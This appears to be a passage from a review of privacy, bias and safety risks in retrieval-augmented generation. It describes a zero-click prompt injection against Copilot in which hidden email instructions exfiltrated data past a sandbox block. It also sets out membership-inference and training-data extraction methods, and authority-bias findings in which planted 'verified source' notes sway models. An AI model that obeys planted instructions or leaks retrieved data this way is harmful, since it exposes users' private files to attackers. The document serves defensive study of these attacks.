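An attacker who cannot use a company's assistant may still be able to plant instructions for it, for example by hiding them in an email to an employee. When the employee later asks the assistant an ordinary question, the retriever may select the email along with private files, and the model may follow the instructions. This is a form of poisoning that aims to leak data rather than change an answer.

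Researchers at Cato AI Labs found three flaws of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named them ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which draws on reporting by BleepingComputer, the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Once Copilot retrieved the email in response to a normal request, data could reach the attacker's server through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, had a documented block on outgoing traffic, but the block did not prevent this.

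Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November 2026. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents ReLeak as a campaign to steal data from victims, but Cato's researchers say they know of no real attacks. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes an earlier flaw that could also have exposed Copilot data, but only after one click from the victim.

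In the ReLeak attacks, the employee is allowed to read the files that Copilot retrieves, so checking the employee's permissions would not stop the leak. The system has to treat the text of incoming emails as untrusted and limit where the assistant can send data.

These cases show what was possible in a widely used product, but not how often real leaks occur. Bodea and colleagues found very few studies that tested live systems, so most research doesn't show this either.

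### Finding out whether a document is in the store

An attacker can learn something private without extracting any text, by working out from a system's answers whether a given document is in its store. This is called membership inference. If a patient's referral letter is in the store of an HIV clinic, the patient probably attends that clinic. Learning that a draft contract is in a company's store could reveal a secret negotiation.

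The attacker must already have the document. For example, an employer might have a letter that an employee handed in to explain sick leave, and want to know which clinic holds a copy. The attacker asks questions whose answers are in the letter but that a model is unlikely to answer correctly without it. Correct answers suggest that the letter is in the store.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, ask five questions about each document. Every question begins with a short summary of the document, which helps the retriever find it. A separate model then checks whether the document supports any sentence in the answer. The score is

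score = average of (supported − declined) over all questions

Here "supported" is 1 if the document supports at least one sentence, and "declined" is 1 if the system says it doesn't know; otherwise each is 0. Four supported answers and one "I don't know" give (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A high score means the document is probably in the store.

The researchers tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical texts, each with 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random document from the store a higher score than a random one from outside. Across four models, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

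In its best case, at a strict setting, the attack identified 90.6% of the stored documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The reliability of a positive result still depends on how likely the document was to be in the store. If an attacker has 10,000 candidate documents and 100 of them are in the store, the attack would flag about 91 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so slightly more than half of its positive results would be wrong. A positive result would be much more reliable for an attacker who already had good reason to suspect that a particular clinic's store held the document.

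*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) turns a document into an exam. By default, the exam has 28 fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about exact details such as numbers, dates and definitions. A program grades the answers against a key. True-or-false questions count least, which makes sense because a model without the document can guess half of them. If the system scores at least 62.2 out of 100, the attacker concludes that the document is in its store. Half of the tested documents were in the store, and the attacker's conclusions were correct at least 97.7% of the time on the same three collections with four models.

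Both groups also tested an older method, the Interrogation Attack, which asks yes-or-no questions. With Llama-3.1-8B on one medical collection, Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.808 for it, while Guan and colleagues measured 0.929. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it five questions per document, although it normally uses about 30. This limit probably explains part of the gap, and it makes their own attack look better by comparison.

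Common defences did little against the new attacks. Rewriting the user's question and the system's answer lowered the accuracy of E-MIA by only 0.2 points, to 98.8%, but lowered that of the Interrogation Attack by 29 points. Three filters for malicious requests let at least 99.7% of the exam questions through. In the other study, GPT-4 flagged only about 6% of the attack's questions as suspicious. A specialised detector caught more, but in the worst case it also flagged 88% of harmless questions.

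Neither study used patient records. These records contain many exact details that no model could have learned in training, which should help an attacker. But they tend to resemble one another, so the retriever might return the wrong patient's record. The attacker would also need access to the clinic's assistant, which most outsiders don't have.

People can also use membership inference to check whether a system has taken in their personal data. Xu and colleagues list a method for doing this from outside the system, called S-RAG.

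### Memorised training data

The generator can also leak private information that it learned in training. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and an attacker can sometimes recover it by giving the model the words that came before it. Retrieval tends to reduce this kind of leak.

Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model whose training data includes the Enron emails. In one attack, 5,000 prompts designed to draw out contact details produced 245 email addresses from the training data. When the system added passages from Wikipedia to the same prompts, the number fell to 2. In another attack, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of 1,000 training texts. It closely reproduced what came next 213 times without retrieval and 70 times with it.

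An instruction to protect private data was much less effective. It reduced the count of phone numbers from 27 to 7 but left the count of email addresses almost unchanged, at 252. Adding 50 tokens of random noise reduced the count of email addresses to 62, an early sign that some of the benefit comes from adding any text to the prompt.

Retrieval can also reduce leaks from the training data while adding leaks from the store. When Zeng and colleagues used a different collection of emails as the store, the model revealed 17 phone numbers from its training data, down from 27, but it also revealed 65 from the store.

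These attacks used single prompts, whereas people usually have conversations with chatbots. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) built a test called CRELT to find out whether the protection lasts. They used three models that had also been trained on the Enron emails. The attacker sends ten messages in each conversation, and the retriever adds two Wikipedia passages to each message. The researchers confirmed that the Wikipedia collection contains none of the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers they were looking for.

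A contact detail counted as leaked only if it was absent from the model's input when the model produced it. This matters because the attacker's first message is the beginning of a real email and already includes some addresses. In the main experiment, 29 to 53% of all matches were already in the input, so counting every match would have greatly exaggerated the leak.

The table gives the average number of contact details disclosed per conversation. With a cleared history, the model receives only the latest message and any retrieved passages. With a full history, it also receives the rest of the conversation so far.

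| Model | Cleared history, no retrieval | Cleared history, retrieval | Full history, no retrieval | Full history, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74 to 83% with a cleared conversation history but by only 26 to 38% with a full one, which is closer to how chatbots normally work. Shortening the history without clearing it did not help. Keeping just the previous message and reply brought disclosure back to about the full-history level or above.

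Much of the reduction did not depend on what the retriever found. Random Wikipedia passages of the same length produced 91 to 99.5% of the effect with a cleared history and 47 to 78% with a full history, though the full-history results varied too much to separate the two causes. A likely explanation is that a model recalls memorised text most easily when the prompt resembles the text that preceded it in training. Any unrelated passage weakens that resemblance, and earlier messages that look like emails may restore it.

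Some of the disclosed addresses may be guesses, because most Enron addresses combine a first name, a last name and the company's domain. Khaderi and colleagues excluded addresses the model could have built from words in its input or reply. With retrieval on, a full history still led to 3.6 to 4.4 times as much disclosure as a cleared one. An attacker would also struggle to tell real details from invented ones, because only 18 to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were real.

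The researchers' figures show that a privacy test with single questions can miss most of the disclosure that occurs in a conversation. They don't show how much a current chatbot would disclose, or how its learned refusals would interact with retrieved text, because the models tested date from 2021 and 2023, are small by current standards and had no instruction tuning or RLHF. The researchers used them because they needed models with public training data, which the leading companies do not provide.

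### Why refusals cannot replace access control

Safety training can teach a model to refuse requests for private information, but it can't teach the model who is entitled to see a document. Suppose a patient's doctor and a curious colleague type the same question, and the retriever returns the same record for both. The generator then receives identical prompts, so no amount of training can make it answer the doctor and refuse the colleague. Always refusing would make the assistant useless to the doctor, while always answering would reveal the diagnosis to the colleague.

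The system could add the user's role and permissions to the prompt, but the model would still have to apply the access rules correctly every time. If it refused 99% of improper requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. If an ordinary program excludes records the user isn't allowed to see before the search, no wording of the question can make the model reveal them, because they never enter the prompt.

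The extraction experiments support this argument. Zeng and colleagues copied private text through chat models that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests, and Xu and colleagues conclude that alignment alone does not prevent private knowledge from being extracted. Refusals can still help as a second barrier, for example when someone has set a permission incorrectly.

### What access checks, redaction and synthetic records cost

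An access check restricts the search to documents that the user may read, and it works best before retrieval. Suppose the system first retrieves the ten best passages from the whole store and then removes eight that the user may not see. The answer is then based on only two passages, and the user may infer from the poor result that restricted documents on the topic exist. If the system applies the permissions first, the user gets the ten best passages from the permitted files. The check doesn't change the answer for a user with access to all the relevant files.

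The check works only if the permissions are correct, and they must also cover summaries, caches and logs made from the original file. The check does not stop an authorised employee from copying thousands of records, so a hospital also needs to limit and monitor how much each person retrieves.

Bodea and colleagues rated how thoroughly papers had tested each defence on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether they released code, used more than one dataset and considered the resources needed to run the defence. Access control scored only 0.17, which reflects limited testing in RAG research more than doubt about the method. Ordinary databases have used access control for decades.

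Redaction removes names, addresses and other identifying details, usually before the system indexes a document. It suits a store of past incidents, where staff want to learn what went wrong and don't need to know who was involved. But a doctor can't look up a current patient whose name has been removed. Even without a name, a rare disease, an age and a small town may together identify someone. Automatic tools also miss some details, and one that finds 99% of 100,000 leaves 1,000 in the store.

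Bodea and colleagues note that redacting the original text can make the embeddings worse, which can in turn worsen the search results and the answers. Redacting only the finished answer avoids this, but by then the private text has passed through the retriever and the prompt, and may have been logged.

Zeng and colleagues tested three simpler changes. Having another model summarise the passages in its own words cut untargeted extraction by about half. But it did little against targeted attacks and increased the number of personal details extracted from the Enron emails, probably because a summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question. Reranking the passages had almost no effect. Requiring a closer match between the message and a passage reduced the leak, but a strict limit also made the system perform worse on ordinary requests.

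*Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes replacing all the real documents in the store with synthetic ones. Synthetic records can preserve general patterns, such as which treatment usually follows a diagnosis, but a doctor can't use them to look up a real patient's allergies. They can also expose private information if the model that writes them copies details from the originals. In the review by Bodea and colleagues, synthetic data scored 0.67 for testing, well above access control, but that score is based on a single paper.

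### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence what a system outputs. The system M must include some randomness. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two stores D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and at ε = 0 the record has no influence. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so adding a patient's record can make any output at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the record is in the store. Seeing the output can raise that estimate to at most 2.72/(1 + 2.72), or 73%.

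The limits add up over several answers. If each of five answers has ε = 1, the total is 5, and the attacker's confidence can rise from 50% to as much as 99.3%. Limiting each answer therefore gives weak protection against an attack that needs only five questions, unless the operator also limits the total.

The expression e^ε/(1 + e^ε) also gives the highest AUC that a membership inference attack can reach against a system with an overall guarantee of ε. For ε = 1 this is 0.73. Nguyen and colleagues tested defences, including noise in the style of differential privacy, on a system using the model Phi4-14B, and their attack still had an AUC of around 0.90. An AUC that high requires an overall ε of at least about 2.2, so the noise can't have provided an overall guarantee of ε = 1.

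An operator also has to decide what counts as one record. If a patient has 20 notes in the store and the guarantee covers each note at ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient as a whole can be as weak as ε = 20.

The definition implies a loss in answer quality. Suppose the assistant would name the correct allergy with 1% probability without the patient's record. With a guarantee of ε = 1, adding the record can raise this to at most 2.72%. A system with this guarantee is therefore useless for looking up individual patients. It can still answer questions on which many records agree, such as how long a certain wound usually takes to heal, because no single record has much effect on the answer.

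Xu and colleagues describe DP-SynRAG, a method that combines differential privacy with synthetic data. It uses its whole ε once, to create a synthetic store. The system can then answer any number of questions from that store without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it no longer uses the real records.

Researchers have published little about the practical drawbacks of these defences. Bodea and colleagues found five papers that proposed differential privacy for protecting the documents, but none considered how much computation or delay this would add. Only 24% of the 72 papers they reviewed discussed such practical matters. They also found no experiment that combined defences at several points in the system, so a hospital that checks permissions, redacts its logs and restricts outgoing links would have to measure for itself how the combination affects its answers.

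## Biased sources and biased conclusions

In one-sided reasoning, the choice of passages, their order or their apparent authority skews the conclusion, even if every passage is true. An example is the hospital assistant that recommends a safety needle after finding only one manufacturer's brochures. Social bias means stereotypes or unequal treatment of groups, such as an answer that assumes an older patient can't use a website. The brochures involve no stereotype, and a model can give a stereotyped answer even when its documents cover every side, so the two need separate tests. Most experiments have measured social bias.

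### Unfair samples in the store

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test whether retrieval makes a model's answers less fair. They gave three tasks to Llama 7B, Llama 13B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the first, the model predicted from a student's background whether the student's reading score was high or low. The second used BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes about age, religion, race and other characteristics. In the third, the model continued a conversation with someone who had mentioned their identity, for example as a Catholic grandmother, and a program scored the reply for toxicity.

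The researchers built six stores for each task, with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% unfair samples. In the completely unfair store of student records, every girl had a high reading score and every boy a low one. The retriever placed the five best matches in the prompt. A store with 20% unfair samples was enough to produce biased responses, and most models became even less fair as the share rose.

These stores are a harsher test than most real ones. The researchers made each unfair BBQ document by pairing a question from the benchmark with its stereotyped answer. The test questions came from the same benchmark, and the prompt told the model to answer from the context. A model that copies the answer to a similar question may therefore be relying on the context as much as showing prejudice. The experiment is good evidence that training towards fair answers does not override retrieved examples, but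 it can't show how often an ordinary document collection would cause harm.

The Llama models seemed fairer than the GPT models on the first two tasks. But they answered fewer than half of the BBQ questions correctly, so some of their apparent fairness probably came from answering at random. With the completely unfair store, the GPT models became slightly less fair on race and sexual orientation and considerably less fair on religion and age. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have put more work into the better-known biases.

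### What the BBQ score measures

Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer them. In an invented example, a grandfather and his granddaughter are trying to book an appointment on a hospital website, and the question is which of them finds it difficult. The right answer is "unknown", and the stereotyped answer is the grandfather. For such questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

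The first factor is the share of questions on which the model failed to answer "unknown". The second factor measures how far the model's definite answers lean toward stereotypes. It is 0 if half of them are stereotyped and 1 if all are.

Suppose a model without retrieval answers "unknown" to 80 out of 100 of these questions and gives stereotyped answers to 12 of the other 20. Its score is 0.2 × (24/20 − 1) = 0.04. With retrieval, it answers "unknown" to only 50 and gives stereotyped answers to 30 of the other 50, so its score rises to 0.5 × (60/50 − 1) = 0.10.

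The lean is the same in both cases, because 60% of the definite answers are stereotyped. The score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the total number of answers, so it rises from (12 − 8)/100 to (30 − 20)/100 as the model gives more definite answers. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that the documents made the model more prejudiced. The result is still worse for users, who receive 30 unsupported stereotyped answers instead of 12.

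Hu and colleagues also count outright refusals as unbiased, which makes a cautious model look less biased. Llama 7B refused about 10% of the questions even without retrieval.

### Why a clean store can still reduce fairness

Even when the store contained no unfair samples (the 0% store), all four models were less fair on the reading-score task than they were without retrieval. The GPT models also became less fair in most BBQ categories, including age, gender and socioeconomic status.

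Hu and colleagues propose that retrieved passages make a model more confident. In their tests, models chose "unknown" less often when given passages, and some of the extra definite answers were stereotyped. The invented figures above follow the same pattern.

The design of the clean store may have encouraged this. According to the paper's main description, each fair BBQ document is a question that contains enough information to settle the answer, followed by that answer. A model given five such documents gets five definite answers and no example of "unknown". Ordinary documents might have a weaker effect.

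Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar drop in caution in a different test. They asked four open models 200 political questions, each with a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, neither of them correct. The store held equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Their bias score is the share of questions with a right-leaning answer minus the share with a left-leaning one, with refusals counted as zero. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores and refusal rates.

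| Model | Bias score, no passage | Bias score, one passage | Refused, no passage | Refused, one passage | Left-leaning share of answers given, no passage | Left-leaning share of answers given, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.30 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.165 | 89% | 15.5% | 95% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.225 | −0.32 | 65.5% | 0% | 83% | 66% |
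| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.32 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 66% |

When the researchers added a passage, the answers that all four models gave became much more balanced. For Gemma and Mistral, however, the score moved further from zero, which looks like more bias. Without a passage, Gemma answered only 22 of the 200 questions, and 21 of those answers leaned left. With a passage, it answered 169.

Retrieval therefore reduced the political lean and removed most of the refusals. Zhao and colleagues point out that refusing is not the same as being fair, since a model that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero. They suspect that safety training produced Gemma's refusals but did not test this. Declining to choose between two opinions is reasonable without evidence, so some of the drop in refusals may be a sensible response to having it.

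*No Free Lunch* also reports that bias can spread between categories. The researchers combined unfair documents about one category with fair documents about another, then tested the models on the second. GPT-4o became less fair on questions involving race when the unfair documents were about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. An operator who removes only racist documents might therefore still get racially biased answers. GPT-4o mini did not show the same pattern, though, and answers about physical appearance and socioeconomic status sometimes became fairer when the unfair documents were about another category. Each category had at most 100 samples, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

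### Larger models and ordinary documents

Later studies used ordinary text instead of stores built to be unfair, and their results conflict on whether retrieval adds bias. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 1,000 stereotyped sentences. The table gives the share of sentences each model agreed with, without retrieval and with three passages from web pages. BM25 is a sparse retriever and Contriever is a dense one.

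| Model | No retrieval | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |
| GLM-4-flash | 13.2% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| GLM-4-plus | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

The two Llama 3 models make the best comparison because they come from the same family and agreed equally often without retrieval. The passages made the smaller model agree more often and the larger one slightly less often. The researchers conclude that small models are worse at detecting passages that would make their answers unfair.

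The smallest model's jump from 2.3% to 57.1% may simply have occurred because long prompts made it worse at following the task and more likely to answer "yes". The web pages came from CRAG, a benchmark of questions about finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge, so many of the passages probably had little to do with the stereotype being tested. The published scores don't rule out this explanation, because they cover only stereotyped sentences and not harmless ones that the model should also reject.

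The choice of retriever made a difference for small models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although they also conclude that it hardly matters. With passages from Wikipedia, the 1-billion-parameter Llama agreed with 16.7% of the stereotypes when the retriever was BM25 and 43.1% when it was Contriever.

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval mostly reduced bias, even in Llama 3 8B, one of the models that did worse with retrieval in the previous study. They criticise earlier work for using documents of only one or two sentences, and used 250-word passages from Wikipedia and from a general web crawl. In their main test, the model fills a blank in a sentence with either a stereotyped word or an alternative. The score for each sentence is

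max(0, log P(stereotyped word) − log P(alternative))

Averaged over all sentences, the score fell from 2.72 without retrieval to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web crawl. It fell in nine of the ten categories, and bias also fell on two other benchmarks. Results for Mistral 7B were mixed. Its score on the same test rose slightly, from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with the web crawl, and its score for socioeconomic stereotypes rose from 1.44 to 2.60 with Wikipedia.

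Like the BBQ score, this measure can change even when the model's lean does not. The formula replaces negative differences with zero. If a model prefers the stereotyped word by 2 in one sentence and the alternative by 2 in the next, it has no overall lean, but its average score is 1. If the retrieved passages halve both preferences, the score falls to 0.5. The measured improvement could therefore mean that retrieval made the model less sure of its choices rather than fairer.

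The same study found that bias rose when the model reasoned step by step before answering. Adding retrieval to reasoning raised the bias score further, from 2.77 to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with the web crawl. Parihar and Cheng argue that retrieval still has a fairness benefit in this case, because bias is less closely correlated with features such as hostile wording. Each experiment ran only once, and neither model was trained to reason the way current models are.

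Some other measured effects are very small. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a topic and two Wikipedia subjects, a woman and a man, and asked whether one or both were relevant to it. Both were, but naming only one also counted as correct. Among correct answers, the share naming only the man exceeded the share naming only the woman by 1.5 percentage points without retrieval and 2.2 with it. In a similar test with Europeans and non-Europeans, retrieval turned a 12-point gap in favour of non-Europeans into a 3-point gap in favour of Europeans.

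Retrieving from stores full of stereotyped answers clearly makes models more prejudiced. With ordinary documents, whether retrieval increases or reduces prejudice depends on the model, the retriever and how researchers measure bias. These results therefore do not support a general rule that retrieval makes models more prejudiced.

### From ranked passages to answers

Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a lean in the passages reaches the answer. They split a store into two groups, such as left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and controlled the probability that each position in the prompt held a passage from the first group. If that probability is m, the lean at that position is 2m − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. They then fitted the formula

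R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L

Here R is the lean of the answers across all questions, E₁ to Eₖ are the leans at each position, the weights w measure how strongly the model responds to each position, and L is roughly the model's own lean.

Suppose a model has weights of 0.5 and 0.3 for two positions, and L = −0.2, a moderate lean to the left. If the first passage is always right-leaning and the second is equally likely to lean left or right, the answers lean right by 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3. If both positions are evenly balanced, the answers still lean left by 0.2. With only the second position balanced, the answers have zero lean when the first passage is right-leaning 70% of the time, which gives the first position a lean of 0.4.

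The formula explained 90 to 99% of the variation in answers to political questions when tested on combinations of leans that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. It was less reliable for gender questions with five passages, where it explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma, which refused many of those questions.

The influence of a passage's position differs between models. On political questions, Llama and Gemma responded most to the first passages, while Qwen responded more evenly across passages. Each passage mattered less as the number of passages grew. Order affects conclusions as well as accuracy, so an operator who changes the generator may need to measure the influence of position again.

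The gender test shows how retrieval can amplify an imbalance in the source documents. The model had to choose between a man and a woman who had both worked in the same occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. About three quarters of the biographies in the store were of men, but the retriever ranked a man's biography first about 90% of the time. Llama, which had chosen almost evenly without retrieval, also chose the man about 90% of the time with it. The result would be the same even if every biography were accurate.

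Wu and colleagues tested order more directly by giving Llama 3 8B two relevant documents, one about a woman and one about a man, and changing only which came first. Answers naming only the man led by 13 points when his document came first and by less than 1 point when the woman's did. When software had shortened the documents, the lead was 19 points with the man's document first and zero with the woman's. The model apparently favours both the first document and the man, so the two effects cancel out when the woman's document comes first.

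### Accurate passages and a wrong conclusion

Selecting evidence can reverse a conclusion even when every study is genuine and the reader reasons correctly. Suppose ten independent and equally good studies have compared a new safety needle with the old one. Three favour the new needle and seven favour the old one. A reader starts at even odds, then doubles the odds that the new needle is better for each study in its favour and halves them for each study against. After reading only the three favourable studies, the reader puts the odds at 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. After reading all ten, the reader puts them at 1 to 16, or 6%.

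A retriever could produce such a selection because the store is one-sided or because the favourable studies use the same words as the question. The user's wording might also cause it, since someone who asks "Why is the new needle better?" could receive mostly documents that favour the new needle.

The evidence on leading questions is thin but somewhat reassuring. To collect conflicting web pages for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) rewrote questions as opposite statements, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and searched Google for both. The results overlapped considerably, and the search for "safe" also found pages arguing that aspartame is unsafe. But the researchers did not set out to measure this effect, and they required pages to contain the shared words exactly, which probably increased the overlap. They also collected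 20 results for each search, and a system that reads only the first three might see a more one-sided set.

Someone can also make the selection of sources one-sided on purpose. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that aim to change a system's stance or tone on a topic rather than a single fact, and others that bias the retriever against a demographic group. A planted opinion is harder to catch than a planted falsehood because it need not contain a false statement. A company that fills a shared folder with accurate but favourable articles about its product may not break any rule. Checking facts would not expose this, but a record of who wrote and added each document might.

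### Apparent authority

A passage can also influence a model more if it sounds official. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a short note naming a wrong answer. When the note attributed that answer to "the verified source", seven of the models abandoned 45 to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not become less accurate.

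The wording of the note mattered more than its presence. In all five open models, a tentative suggestion changed the fewest answers and the claim of verification changed the most. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found a similar pattern with endorsements from people. Across 11 models and questions in mathematics, law and medicine, a wrong endorsement misled models more often when the endorser had greater expertise, and it also made them more confident in the wrong answer.

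Giving weight to real expertise is sensible. In RAG, however, a claim of authority is often just part of the retrieved text, which is dangerous because anyone who can edit a page can write that its contents are verified.

Kumar and Chopra also tested whether this is the same tendency as agreeing with users, which developers already train against. They compared the effect of the source's note with that of a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. In most of the models, the note changed more answers than the user did.

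They then looked inside the open models. At each step, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for prompts with and without the source's note, and took the difference between the two averages as the "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction, they subtracted the part of the model's internal state that lay along it:

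h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h is the state, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how far the state points that way.

In three open models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11. The two directions are not fully separate, since removing the source direction in one of these models, OLMo 3.1, also cut agreement with the user by 37 points. Even so, the results suggest that a model trained not to flatter its users could still defer to a document described in its own text as verified.

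In the main tests, the researchers put the note directly in the prompt. They also tried placing it in a block formatted as a retrieved document, but did not run a retriever. In that format, removing the source direction lowered agreement with the wrong answer by about 20 to 31 points. They did not check whether models still benefit from correct sources after the source direction is removed, so removing it is not yet a practical remedy.

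### What models find convincing

In the authority tests, nothing in the prompt contradicted the note. Wan and colleagues tested how a model answers when two sources disagree. They gave it one web passage that answered a question "yes" and another that answered it "no", and told it to use only those texts. They ran each pair in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of such pairings in which the model gives that passage's answer.

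Relevance to the question mattered most. A passage won considerably more often when it opened with an added sentence saying that the text was about the question, even though that sentence contained no evidence. Changes that people tend to find persuasive, such as adding scientific references, had little effect or made the passage less convincing. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, and the text they read did not explicitly include web addresses or publication dates.

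These findings don't necessarily conflict with the authority results. A list of references supports a passage indirectly, while a note that a verified source endorses an answer states the answer directly. In both experiments, a writer could make a passage more influential without improving its evidence.

Asking the model which passage it trusts wouldn't reveal the problem. Wan and colleagues had models rate how convincing each passage was, and the ratings had little relation to which passages' answers the models adopted. Adding conflicting evidence may not reliably lower a model's confidence either. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models handled supporting evidence well, but conflicting evidence had no statistically significant effect on their confidence.

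### Balancing, filtering and summarising

One remedy is to choose passages that lead to balanced answers, which Zhao and colleagues do with FARO, a method based on their formula. For each question, FARO adjusts every passage's relevance score according to the passage's group and the weight of its position. It tries 81 strengths of adjustment and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted lean, over all the questions, is between −0.1 and 0.1.

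The measured lean fell within the limit in 17 of 24 combinations of model, topic and number of passages. With two passages, Llama's gender lean went from −0.80 to 0.02. The passages were less relevant, scoring 0.89 on a scale from 0 (the least relevant selection available) to 1 (the most relevant). This score measures similarity to the question, so it doesn't show whether the answers became less accurate. Balancing did not help Gemma on political questions with two passages, where its lean went from −0.145 to −0.155. FARO also needs a label for each passage's group, which few real collections have.

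Filters remove passages instead of reordering them. Zhang and colleagues had the model reject retrieved documents that could introduce bias, then restore any that were essential to the question. With Llama 3 8B and Contriever, agreement with stereotypes fell from 25.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy on a separate set of factual questions fell only from 21.4% to 21.0%. But agreement with stereotypes rose from 39.6% to 42.6% with Mistral 7B and from 22.6% to 25.6% with GPT-4o mini. A model that can't recognise a biased passage while answering may also miss it while filtering.

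Even a good filter could remove the wrong documents. A hospital's report on unequal pain treatment has to describe the stereotypes that led to it, and a filter might reject the report for mentioning them.

The same researchers also retrained the retriever to prefer passages that made a fair answer more likely. This lowered the smallest Llama's agreement with stereotypes from 57.1% to 24.2%, but Llama 3 8B's agreement fell only from 25.0% to 24.7%. Retraining the retriever with signals from the smallest model worked somewhat better for Llama 3 8B, reducing its agreement to 22.0%.

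Hu and colleagues compared several changes to the system using a completely unfair store of conversations. Switching to a sparse retriever or reranking the passages had little effect, and expanding the query helped slightly. Having GPT-3.5 summarise the passages reduced toxicity the most, probably because a summary leaves out insults that aren't essential to the content. But the test didn't measure one-sided evidence, and a summary of three brochures from one manufacturer would still favour that manufacturer.

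### When the evidence is lopsided

Equal representation makes sense in Zhao and colleagues' test because they wrote questions with two equally acceptable answers, but they state that equal representation is not a general requirement. If nine good studies find that a needle prevents injuries and one does not, showing the model one study from each side would make a fairly settled question look open.

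Matching the proportions in the store isn't a safe rule either. The number of documents reflects how much people have written, and ten web pages may repeat the same press release. A better target for factual questions is the balance of independent evidence, weighted by quality, but estimating it takes the kind of judgement that models lacked in the experiments on convincing evidence.

For questions of opinion, an operator has to decide whether to balance the passages or the answers. In the invented example with a left-leaning model, balanced answers required ranking a right-leaning passage first 70% of the time. A user who opened the sources would see a biased list and might reasonably object, even though that bias corrected for the model's own.

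A balanced average can also hide one-sided answers. FARO's limit applies to the whole set of questions, so a system could score zero by always taking the left-leaning side on taxation and the right-leaning side on policing, even though someone who asked only about taxation would never see the other side.

Rearranging the passages can't help in the case of the hospital's needles, because the store contains nothing from the other manufacturers. The assistant could search elsewhere for independent comparisons. If it finds none, it could tell the manager that all its evidence comes from one company, which would be more useful than a recommendation or a refusal.

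## How much retrieval weakens refusals

A model that stops refusing political questions once it has a retrieved passage may be responding sensibly. But having documents is no reason to help with a fraud or a weapon, so these requests are a clearer test of whether safety training still works when a model uses retrieval.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues ran the first large test. They took 5,592 harmful questions from public collections and sorted them into 16 categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and tailored financial advice. Eleven models answered every question in three settings. In the first, they used only their own knowledge. In the second, they were told to use only five passages that a BM25 retriever had pulled from English Wikipedia. In the third, they could use both. Nobody planted passages or disguised the questions. A safety classifier,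 Llama Guard 2, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

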